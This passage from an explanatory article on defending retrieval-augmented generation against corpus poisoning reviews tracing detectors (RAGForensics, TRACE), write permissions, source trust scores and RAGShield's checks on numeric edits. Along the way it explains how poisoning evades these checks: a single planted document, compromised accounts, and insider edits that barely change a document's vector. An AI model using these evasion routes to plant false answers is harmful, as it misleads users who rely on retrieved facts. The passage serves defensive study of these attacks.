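In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of RAGForensics on PoisonedRAG's question-specific texts. It detected 85–99% of the attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. They also present TRACE, which doesn't need a complaint to start. It uses gradients to find the words in each retrieved document that most influence the model's answer, and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several documents. With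 balanced settings, it detected 88% of attacks, with false alarms on 13% of clean queries.

Genuine documents can agree too. When Chen and colleagues chose clean cases in which at least three documents supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. The result comes from only 17 questions, each tested on three models, but it illustrates a general problem with looking for agreement, which is that a well-documented fact and a coordinated lie can look similar. The method also fails when there is only one planted document, because there is no agreement to detect.

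Tracing works best if the system records which documents it used for each answer, since the corpus may have changed by the time somebody complains. The main limitation of tracing is that somebody has to notice the error first.

### Controlling who can write

Restricting who can add documents works whether the poison targets a question or a trigger. Mohanty and colleagues point out that a search library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may add one. The surrounding software has to check permissions, record each document's source and, where the stakes justify it, hold new documents for review.

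Some defences also give each source a trust score based on its record. Kumar and Sahaym tested such a score, but they had assigned the source labels themselves, so the labels alone perfectly separated planted from genuine documents. They rightly don't count this as evidence of detection. A real attacker might use a compromised account with a good record.

Permissions also don't stop insiders. Mohanty and colleagues' RAGShield is designed for cases in which an authorised person changes a number in a genuine document, such as raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The document's vector barely changes (its cosine similarity to the original is above 0.999), so methods that compare vectors can't detect the edit. RAGShield instead extracts the numbers and checks them against several trusted sources and a calendar of expected updates.

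A mailbox or a search engine for the open web has to accept text from strangers, but for questions where a false answer could do serious harm, the system could search only a small collection of approved documents. A planted document would have less competition there, so operators would have to strictly control who can add to the collection.
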